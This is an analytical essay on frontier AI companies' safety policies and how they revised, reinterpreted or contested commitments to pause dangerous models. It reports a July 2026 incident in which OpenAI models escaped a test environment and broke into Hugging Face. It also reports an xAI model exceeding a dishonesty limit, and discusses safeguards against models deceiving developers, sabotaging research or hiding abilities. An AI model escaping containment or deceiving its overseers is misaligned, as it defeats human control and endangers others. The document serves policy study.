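Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also changed the definition of a highly capable model, on which both promises to delay depend. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9).

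Anthropic said the second test would not be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slowed it down, keeping overall progress constant. Anthropic would then have no strong reason to expect progress to accelerate. In that situation, a company could depend heavily on AI to build its next models, but neither promise to delay would apply if it could not yet replace its whole research staff.

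### The case for the change

Anthropic's argument combines a claim about competition with three reasons why its original plan had not worked. Set out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. What matters to society is the total risk from all developers, and a company that pauses alone may increase it. Careless developers would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence others.
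2. Capability thresholds have proved ambiguous, so reaching one does not give a company strong evidence with which to persuade governments and rivals.
3. Governments have not acted as Anthropic hoped, and federal policy in the United States has come to favour competitiveness and growth.
4. Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that its highest security level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

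Anthropic concludes that it should commit only to measures it can carry out alone and present the rest as recommendations for everyone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued for this at greater length. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

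### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

The first premise is a prediction, since Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Whether a pause would do harm depends on how far ahead the company is, how long it pauses, and how others respond.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but see a benefit to pausing that Anthropic leaves out of its argument. A pause would credibly signal that a company considered the danger serious, and it might push others to solve the collective problem. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release would not have the same effect. The signal is credible because pausing is expensive, which is also why companies are reluctant to promise it.

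A defender of the change can reply that a pause would fail as a signal if the evidence were weak. Outsiders might conclude that the company was exaggerating, and its rivals would gain customers and staff. This is a reasonable argument against pausing on weak evidence, but it does not rule out a commitment to pause when the evidence is strong.

How much one company's pause reduces risk also depends on the kind of danger. In a hypothetical example, three developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a model and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Its pause reduces the risk by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 10 if it were the only developer.

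Suppose the danger comes from a terrorist who needs help from only one unguarded model, and the chance of an attack is 10% if any such model exists. If one of three developers with unguarded models stops alone, two such models remain and the risk is still 10%, so stopping does not directly reduce it.

Marginal risk analysis is therefore more convincing for misuse than for accidents with a company's own models. Yet Anthropic's promises are firmer on misuse, where it will maintain its existing protections whatever its rivals do. For the danger that its own models might sabotage safety work, it promises mainly to report on their capabilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk. Anthropic's second argument, about losing influence, is separate from marginal risk. It applies to every kind of danger, but it assumes that a company must stay near the front of AI development to be useful.

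### Ambiguous thresholds

The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from biology. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests the company could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous too, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

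Anthropic's old policy had a rule for cases where it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without proof that it needed them. Ambiguity therefore did not stop Anthropic from acting on its own, but it made persuading others harder. This was a failure of the plan, because Anthropic had hoped the thresholds would prompt governments and rivals to act.

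Supporters of version 3.0 also argue that the pause commitment made risk assessment less honest. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Without that disincentive, staff should find it easier to write frankly about risk.

Any rule with consequences gives people a reason to avoid triggering it. This is partly why auditors and regulators exist, and a company could let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for a pause. Anthropic says no well-established organisation yet performs the kind of external review it wants. That explains why it could not hand over the decision in February 2026, but it could have kept the commitment while helping to build such an organisation.

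### Was the change made as the commitment came close to binding?

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. In version 3.0, the company removed this threshold and kept only a higher one.

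Critics can reasonably find the timing suspicious, but crossing AI R&D-4 would not by itself have forced a pause. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered part of that case. The more demanding security standard, meant to stop theft by states, applied from the next threshold up.

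So the duty to make a full safety case was close to binding, and the duty to pause was probably further off. Anthropic says it chose to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. Changing a rule early is more honest than breaking it at the last moment, but it also meant that nobody learned whether Anthropic would have kept its promise when doing so required a sacrifice.

Williams and Freund think a pause was always unlikely. They still see the loss of the commitment as harmful, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulation. They expect that, without the commitment, Anthropic will be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

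### Regulation and the people who relied on the promise

Anthropic complains that governments have acted slowly, but it also counts laws in California and New York, along with the EU's code of practice, as successes for its original plan because they require developers to publish safety frameworks. In its view, none of these successes solves the problem of a careful company having to stop alone.

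Williams and Freund argue that if the central problem is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for rules that bind everyone, and they think its efforts fall short of what its own reasoning implies. They acknowledge that the political climate makes this difficult. Anthropic only partly accepts their conclusion. It can cite its plan for a "regulatory ladder", a set of proposed policies that become stricter as risk rises, and its promise to report on its advocacy whenever it relies heavily on marginal risk.

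The old commitment had also influenced decisions outside Anthropic. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now weaken theirs without adding anything like Risk Reports. Mowshowitz, in a piece subtitled *A Matter of Trust*, asks how far Anthropic broke its promises.

The defence is that anyone could read the escape clause. This defence is stronger for the later versions than for the first. The 2023 text explicitly committed Anthropic to pause except in an extreme emergency, and its footnote about competitors weighed against relaxing safeguards because of a rival. After October 2024, a careful reader would have known that the company might lower its safeguards for that reason. But Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding and did not correct that impression.

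They nevertheless prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment, explain why, and add new measures over the two alternatives they consider. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but they became more positive after studying it.

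Williams and Freund reasonably prefer honesty to a promise that nobody will keep. But that preference supports replacing an unrealistic promise with the strongest realistic one, and they say themselves that Anthropic could have promised more. They suggest minimum staffing or investment for the goals in the Roadmap, or mandatory board approval for releasing models above a certain capability level. Either commitment would add little burden, and neither depends on what competitors do.

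### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two other developers have made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that a reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

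In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic drew a similar distinction between industry recommendations and its own commitments a year later, but explained in much more detail what it would do alone.

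The clauses differ mainly in which safeguards a developer must keep if a rival is careless. OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but only to a level above the rival's. Anthropic keeps its existing protections, but the stronger ones it once planned for more dangerous models become optional. Google DeepMind's general warning does not commit it to staying above a rival's level or to keeping its existing protections.

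### How safeguards can ratchet down

A small model with invented numbers shows why these limits matter. Three developers, A, B and C, have safeguards that score 9, 6 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. In each round, every developer lowers its safeguards as far as its competitor clause permits, and none raises them.

If the clause lets each company match its least careful rival, A and B both drop to 3 in the first round. C stays at 3, because its least careful rival was at 6. All three companies are then at 3 and no company drops further, but the careful ones have lost most of their protection.

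The decline does not stop if companies underestimate one another's safeguards. Outsiders can rarely see all of a developer's safeguards, so suppose each company thinks its rivals' are 10% weaker than they are. A and B drop to 2.7. In the next round, C believes its rivals are at about 2.4 and drops to that level, as do A and B. Each further round lowers the level by another 10%.

A clause like OpenAI's can prevent this. If each company must stay 20% above what it believes its least careful rival is doing, A and B settle at 3 × 0.9 × 1.2, or about 3.2, and C has no reason to move.

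| Rule for A, B and C | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the least careful rival, with perfect information | 9, 6, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Match, but underestimate rivals by 10% | 9, 6, 3 | 2.7, 2.7, 3 | 2.4, 2.4, 2.4 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Stay 20% above the same underestimate | 9, 6, 3 | 3.2, 3.2, 3 | 3.2, 3.2, 3 | 3.2, 3.2, 3 |
| The same, but A and B never go below 5 | 9, 6, 3 | 5, 5, 3 | 5, 5, 3 | 5, 5, 3 |

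In general, if companies underestimate their rivals by a fraction *e* and must stay above their estimate by a fraction *m*, the lowest level stops falling when

(1 + *m*)(1 − *e*) ≥ 1

With an error of 10%, the margin has to be at least 11.1%. OpenAI's condition specifies no margin, so a company that stayed only slightly above a mistaken estimate would still contribute to the decline. Its requirement to judge the effect on overall risk might stop the decline earlier, depending on how strictly the company applied it.

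A margin stops the ratchet but leaves A and B close to C. As the last row shows, only a floor that does not depend on rivals keeps them well above C. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections is such a floor. Its weakness is that it stays fixed while the danger grows. If today's models need safeguards of 4 and next year's need 8, a floor of 5 is enough now but will be three points short next year.

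The model assumes that companies use every permission they have, but they might not. It also leaves out upward pressure on safeguards, such as Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards when it can do so cheaply. But that promise does not cover expensive safeguards, which competition is most likely to discourage.

### A dispute about acting alone, or a rejection of the duty?

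One reason to call Anthropic's change applicatory contestation is that the company still says developers of very dangerous models should have to make a strong argument for safety, and that third parties should decide whether the argument is good enough. It disputes only whether one company must meet that standard while others ignore it. The policy would also still forbid a release in some circumstances, for instance if Anthropic had a clear lead and could not show that a highly capable model was safe.

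On the other side, the core of the duty to stop is that each company should not develop or deploy a model whose dangers it cannot adequately contain. The Seoul text makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless. The duty would be much easier to keep without such competition, so an exception for competition covers most of the cases in which the duty matters. Anthropic also ranks staying at the frontier above stopping when the two conflict. Lesch and colleagues counted a similar ranking as validity contestation when governments put peace or sovereignty above the prosecution of war crimes.

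The comparison with those governments is imperfect because Anthropic defends its exception as a way to prevent catastrophe, which is the purpose of the duty itself. A government that put sovereignty first was pursuing a different goal. If Anthropic is right that pausing alone would increase the total risk, its exception serves the norm.

The three questions for classifying a developer's statement give mixed results for Anthropic's change. Anthropic accepts the core claim for the industry but only conditionally for itself. The norm as Anthropic interprets it could still forbid something, but the exception has no clear limit, because Anthropic has not defined a "significant lead" and nobody outside the company can reliably check how it compares its safeguards with its rivals'. The change is therefore applicatory for now, but it is one of the cases most likely to become a permanent dispute.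 OpenAI's clause is more clearly applicatory, since the company must announce when it uses the clause and stay above a named standard. Google DeepMind's warning is harder to classify because the company says so little about when it would apply.

Anthropic's later conduct could change this assessment. If it had a clear lead, could not make a strong argument for safety and released a highly capable model anyway, the remaining part of the duty would have failed in the situation it was meant to cover. If it delayed such a model despite a substantial sacrifice, the claim that it objects only to stopping alone would become much more credible.

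## Reinterpreted thresholds and missed commitments

Anthropic openly rewrote its promise to pause. A developer can also leave the wording of a published promise unchanged but interpret it as requiring less. Zhu's comparison of old and new frameworks found that companies loosened most of the commitments they edited, but it would not detect this kind of reinterpretation.

A company can reinterpret a promise to match safeguards to thresholds by redefining the threshold or the safeguard, or by changing what evidence counts. It can also redefine the act that requires the safeguard, usually a release, for instance by treating a much more capable model as a new mode of an old one. Companies often write the new interpretation into the next version of a framework, so some cases are both reinterpretations and revisions.

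### Redefining the threshold or the safeguard

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) includes a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reaches it once its use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The previous version gave a number as an example, usually quoted as "(e.g. 2x)".

Because the number was only an example, Google could always have argued for a higher or lower one. But a critic who showed that progress had doubled would have had a strong case that Google had reached the threshold. Under the new wording, Google could reply that a doubling was not substantial, and nothing in the text would contradict it. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions, but removing the number does not seem to have sharpened this one. Google did extend its safety reviews to large internal deployments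 of models at the research thresholds.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP included a threshold of two years' progress in one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities advanced twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April 2026, Anthropic said it meant that capabilities advanced twice as fast.

The two readings can be far apart. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of progress depends equally on research labour *L* and computing power *C*:

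rate = √(*L* × *C*)

If researchers become twice as productive and computing power stays the same, the rate rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. They would have to become four times as productive to double the rate. On these assumptions, the threshold takes effect much later under the interpretation Anthropic chose than under the other one. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, and the company may have intended this interpretation all along.

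A company can also keep a threshold but weaken the safeguards it requires. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote listing the attackers its security standard did not have to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state.

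Anthropic called the revision minor and published a marked-up copy. Its October 2024 plans included an insider threat programme and a rule that several people must approve access to model weights, so it had not given up on controlling insiders. But the plans were not binding, and after the amendment Anthropic could meet its standard without showing that the controls would stop a skilled employee. The timing raises suspicion, although no public evidence shows that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. By contrast, Google later recommended extra measures against insiders for models at its misuse thresholds.

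### Changing what counts as evidence

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring it to. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the promised sixfold safety margin.

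Weak testing and a missing margin both make it easier to conclude that a model is safe. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. It then changed some of the rules to match its practice, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and noting that it could not yet predict the margin with confidence. Still, by voluntarily disclosing and explaining its lapses, Anthropic treated the commitment as something it owed to others.

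Anthropic's evidence became more subjective as its models improved. To avoid relying on judgement alone when it ruled out the AI R&D-4 threshold, it promised to report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky as saying the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

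Google allows itself to judge its research thresholds partly by how much its models have accelerated its own work. It can also base its early warnings on that information "rather than on evaluation scores". Google reasons that nobody else is likely to try much harder than it does to use its models for AI research. That is plausible, and direct experience may well be better evidence than a benchmark. However, outsiders can repeat a benchmark but cannot observe how much faster Google's researchers are working.

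### Redefining the act

On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgraded version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Version 3.0 of Google's framework required the company to reassess a model when a new version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

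The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, the document that describes a model and its tests. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

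That is only an inference. Even if Google's first answer was true, it did not settle whether reassessment was required, because the framework made that depend on what a version could do. Two months later, Google changed the relevant rules in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a model | Google reassesses it after a material gain in capability | Google must also believe that the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk |
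| Release to a few trusted testers | No exemption | Google may skip the full assessment if it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Internal use of models at the research thresholds | "Large scale" deployments need a review | "High-risk" deployments need a review |
| An early warning is triggered | Google assesses the model and plans a response | The response may include changing the warning threshold |
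| Risks below the main thresholds | No formal levels | New levels for lesser biological and chemical risks and for models that could evade oversight |

Google had already given the second condition in the first row as its reason for reassessing new model versions. Version 3.1 made it a requirement, so a large jump in performance no longer triggers a full assessment unless Google also thinks the jump affects the risk. Google can fairly say that a model that gets better at translation is not necessarily more dangerous. By Zhu's count, version 3.1 also strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

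xAI gave a simpler answer when one of its models failed a test. A week after it set its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test in August 2025, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

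### GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it applied a threshold against its own interest and reinterpreted a safeguard in its favour. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). A model at this level removes existing obstacles to carrying out cyber attacks on a large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

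OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more cautious than Altman, saying that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In the most realistic test, a simulated network, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. But OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level, and the model had failed every task in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the model fell short.

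Because of the designation, customers who often used the riskier cyber functions had to verify their identity, and OpenAI accepted that its monitors would sometimes block harmless work. These safeguards addressed misuse by customers. The dispute was about whether the High designation also required safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities.

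The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated its own published framework when it released the model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group also accused OpenAI of breaking the state's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

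OpenAI had already given its defence in the system card, where it said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were meant to apply only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to clarify the framework in a future version.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said OpenAI's wording did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. A commentary from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already described cyber as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Its author had no stake in the later dispute, but the summary was short and might have left out a condition. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI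 should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's interpretation also depended on evidence that it admitted was weak. It had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Those experts may have been right, but some evidence in the card counts against their view. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated network suggested better long-range autonomy, and the US government's testing centre found the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours.

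OpenAI treated uncertainty in opposite ways in the same document. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out. It also lacked a good test for long-range autonomy, but in that case it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. A consistently precautionary approach would have required them. OpenAI did monitor its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not meet the standard for a formal report on internal safeguards.

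In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the incident clearly showed long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level above High, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

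Whether the models had reached the Critical threshold also depended on wording. Under one of two definitions, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the definition, read plainly, covered the attack, but acknowledged that the quoted phrase might require more serious flaws than those the models had used. OpenAI did not say whether the models were Critical and promised a technical report.

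The threshold did eventually constrain OpenAI. In August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. This designation burdened OpenAI more than the one in February, but it followed a public attack that would have made a lower designation hard to defend. The February designation is better evidence that OpenAI will apply a threshold without outside pressure.

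### How well companies keep their commitments

Individual disputes do not show how often companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest.

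The average score was 53.3%, with Apple lowest at 13.3% and OpenAI highest at 83.3%. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every type of risk named in the commitments, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the US government.

Companies did worst at showing that they protected model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic mentioned an insider threat programme. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits their other results. None of the other five companies met all three indicators, so together they could have met at most 10 of a possible 48, or 20.8%.

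A score of zero means only that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence. Companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Other choices by the researchers raised scores. Many companies passed the watermarking indicators because they made no audio or image models, and a company could earn a point for one helpful step even if its other actions undermined that step.

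The scope of the commitments had also changed. In July 2023 they covered models more powerful than any on the market, so a company behind its rivals might never have released a covered model. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best. This new definition made the commitments stricter. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model.

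The other broad measure is an annual index of what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators and found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to the 2023 average of 37. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic five. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

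The fall is hard to interpret because the index changed. The 2025 edition used different indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. In 2024 every company submitted a report on itself, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Some of the decline is real, since some companies stopped disclosing facts they had published before. But many of the indicators concern training data, energy use or market reach, so a lower score does not necessarily mean weaker safety testing.

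The two studies share some authors and a similar method, and neither measures the duty to stop, but they rank companies differently. OpenAI came first for the White House commitments but second to last among the six companies that the transparency index has covered since 2023.

### When reinterpretation empties a norm

No company in these cases denied that it should control dangerous models. Disputes over how a norm applies usually do little harm if someone settles them, as other governments did over the cyclone in Myanmar. When critics rejected OpenAI's interpretation of its framework, the model was already on sale, and OpenAI would still write the clarification itself. As Gallagher points out, no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a release.

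Small exceptions can also accumulate. Suppose a commitment originally covers 100 risky releases, and each new interpretation exempts a fifth of those still covered. After three interpretations it covers about 51 (100 × 0.8³), and after ten it covers about 11 (100 × 0.8¹⁰). Each exception might be reasonable on its own, and the company could truthfully say it had never abandoned the commitment. Other interpretations widen commitments, as OpenAI's precautionary designations and Google's new levels for lesser risks did, and a fair assessment has to count both kinds.

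OpenAI's February 2026 interpretation is best classed as applicatory contestation. It left the norm with some force, because it still required safeguards for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. That requirement was tested once critics could point to such a model. OpenAI tightened its internal controls that August, which suggests that it accepted the duty, but only after its models had broken into another company.

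Google's version 3.1 is harder to classify. Google could still hold back a model under it, but whether a more capable version of a model gets a full assessment now depends on what Google believes about the risk, and outsiders cannot check that belief. The change is therefore applicatory contestation for now, with an exception that has no clear limit.

xAI came closest to hollowing out a commitment, since it exempted a model from its limit on dishonesty within a week and later dropped the number altogether. At no point did it have to argue that releasing a dishonest model was right.

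## Outright rejection of the safety norm

Some investors and writers openly reject the idea that developers should hold back dangerous models, and some politicians come close. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory, such rejection should harm a norm more than any argument about tests or thresholds. The harm depends partly on how good the arguments are and partly on who makes them.

### The accelerationist case

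Accelerationists believe that people ought to speed up technological progress. The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies. The manifesto lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names for what it calls a sixty-year campaign against technology. Andreessen had argued for AI at greater length that June, in an essay for a16z that called developing and spreading AI a moral obligation. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, he was a norm entrepreneur promoting a rival norm.

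Andreessen did not number his premises, but his two texts contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Delaying AI costs lives and economic growth.
2. The catastrophes that precaution is supposed to prevent are speculative.
3. Precaution concentrates power in governments and large companies.
4. Rivals, above all China, will not wait.
5. Developers should therefore not hold models back for fear of catastrophe, and nobody should expect or force them to.

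The US vice-president, JD Vance, used milder versions of premises 1, 3 and 4 at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

### The cost of delay

Andreessen thinks AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He calls the deaths that result from blocking the development of such an AI "a form of murder". He also argues that only technology can keep an economy growing indefinitely, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited.

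People who favour safety commitments admit that delay has drawbacks. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford suggests that driverless cars are probably already safer than human drivers, although regulators hold them to very high standards and have not let companies introduce them quickly. He also cites American environmental reviews, which sometimes take more than four years and have held up clean energy projects.

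The duty to stop is much narrower than a general slowdown. It applies only to a model whose dangers the developer cannot contain, and the developer can still sell its other models. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the people AI might kill.

His accounting has to include those lives too. Suppose a new model would save 10,000 lives a month, and its developer holds it back for three months at a cost of 30,000 lives. If the developer fears a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, the delay saves lives on balance when it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than

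30,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.3 percentage points

These numbers are invented, but they show that the harm from delay is not enough to decide the question. Andreessen's argument also depends on the chance of catastrophe being very small, or on delay doing very little to reduce it.

### Is the danger speculative?

Andreessen calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code, so it is not alive and has no goals. He adds that people who fear this outcome cannot say what would test or falsify their hypothesis, or how anyone would know the danger was near.

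The inference from "not alive" to "has no goals" is weak. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply by another technology investor, mocks it for packing so many questionable assumptions into one short sentence. A chess program isn't alive, but it reliably works towards checkmate. The OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 weren't alive either. That attack shows that software can do serious harm outside the limits its developer set, though it does not show that an AI will ever try to kill anyone.

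Andreessen's question about how to recognise danger is better. Anthropic introduced capability thresholds three months after his essay. They are an attempt to answer the question, because a test can show either that a model can help someone make a pathogen or that it can't. The answer is still incomplete, as Anthropic found when its biology tests gave ambiguous results.

Andreessen also concedes more than his manifesto suggests. In the June essay he agreed that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, which is the danger that most biological and cyber thresholds address. He therefore accepts part of the factual basis for the norm but disputes the remedy, and would rely instead on existing criminal law and on using AI for defence.

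Existing law can punish harmful uses of AI. After a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 1991 telephone law. But the fine came after the calls. Wildeford points out that most industries learn from disasters. A dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. If a catastrophe could be that large, a developer has to act on uncertain evidence, because proof may come too late.

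Andreessen rejects this kind of reasoning as the Precautionary Principle, which he says would have prevented nearly all progress since humans first used fire. He blames it for the failure to build more nuclear power stations, and the example has some force. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, counters that airworthiness rules keep aeroplanes extremely safe. He adds that Andreessen calls for testing ideas empirically but cites no empirical study in the manifesto. Precaution can evidently be too strict or about right, so invoking the principle does not show that a particular safeguard is a mistake.

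### Precaution and concentrated power

Andreessen borrows a theory about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" wanted the ban for moral reasons, while "bootleggers" supported it because they profited from it. He argues that the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the largest banks shaped the new law and became larger. In his view, big AI companies are using sincere fears about AI to get rules that protect them from competition.

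Vance made the same point in Paris, saying that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). He said that Europe's privacy law had brought smaller firms endless compliance costs, and that some companies had simply blocked European users.

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, who had written that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a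 Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, a well-known technology investor, took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

A speaker's motive does not make a warning false, and Andreessen himself says pointing out motives is not enough. He and Sacks are open to the same suspicion, since Andreessen's firm profits if AI start-ups grow quickly and Sacks is also a venture capitalist.

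Still, large companies do sometimes benefit from regulation, and the charge is more plausible for some of the four duties than for others. Writing frameworks and reports might burden a small developer, while a large one can easily afford the staff. The duty to stop is a poor way to shut out competitors, because a company that honours it loses sales while its rivals catch up, and the largest companies are the most likely to build a model dangerous enough to trigger it.

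### The argument from physics

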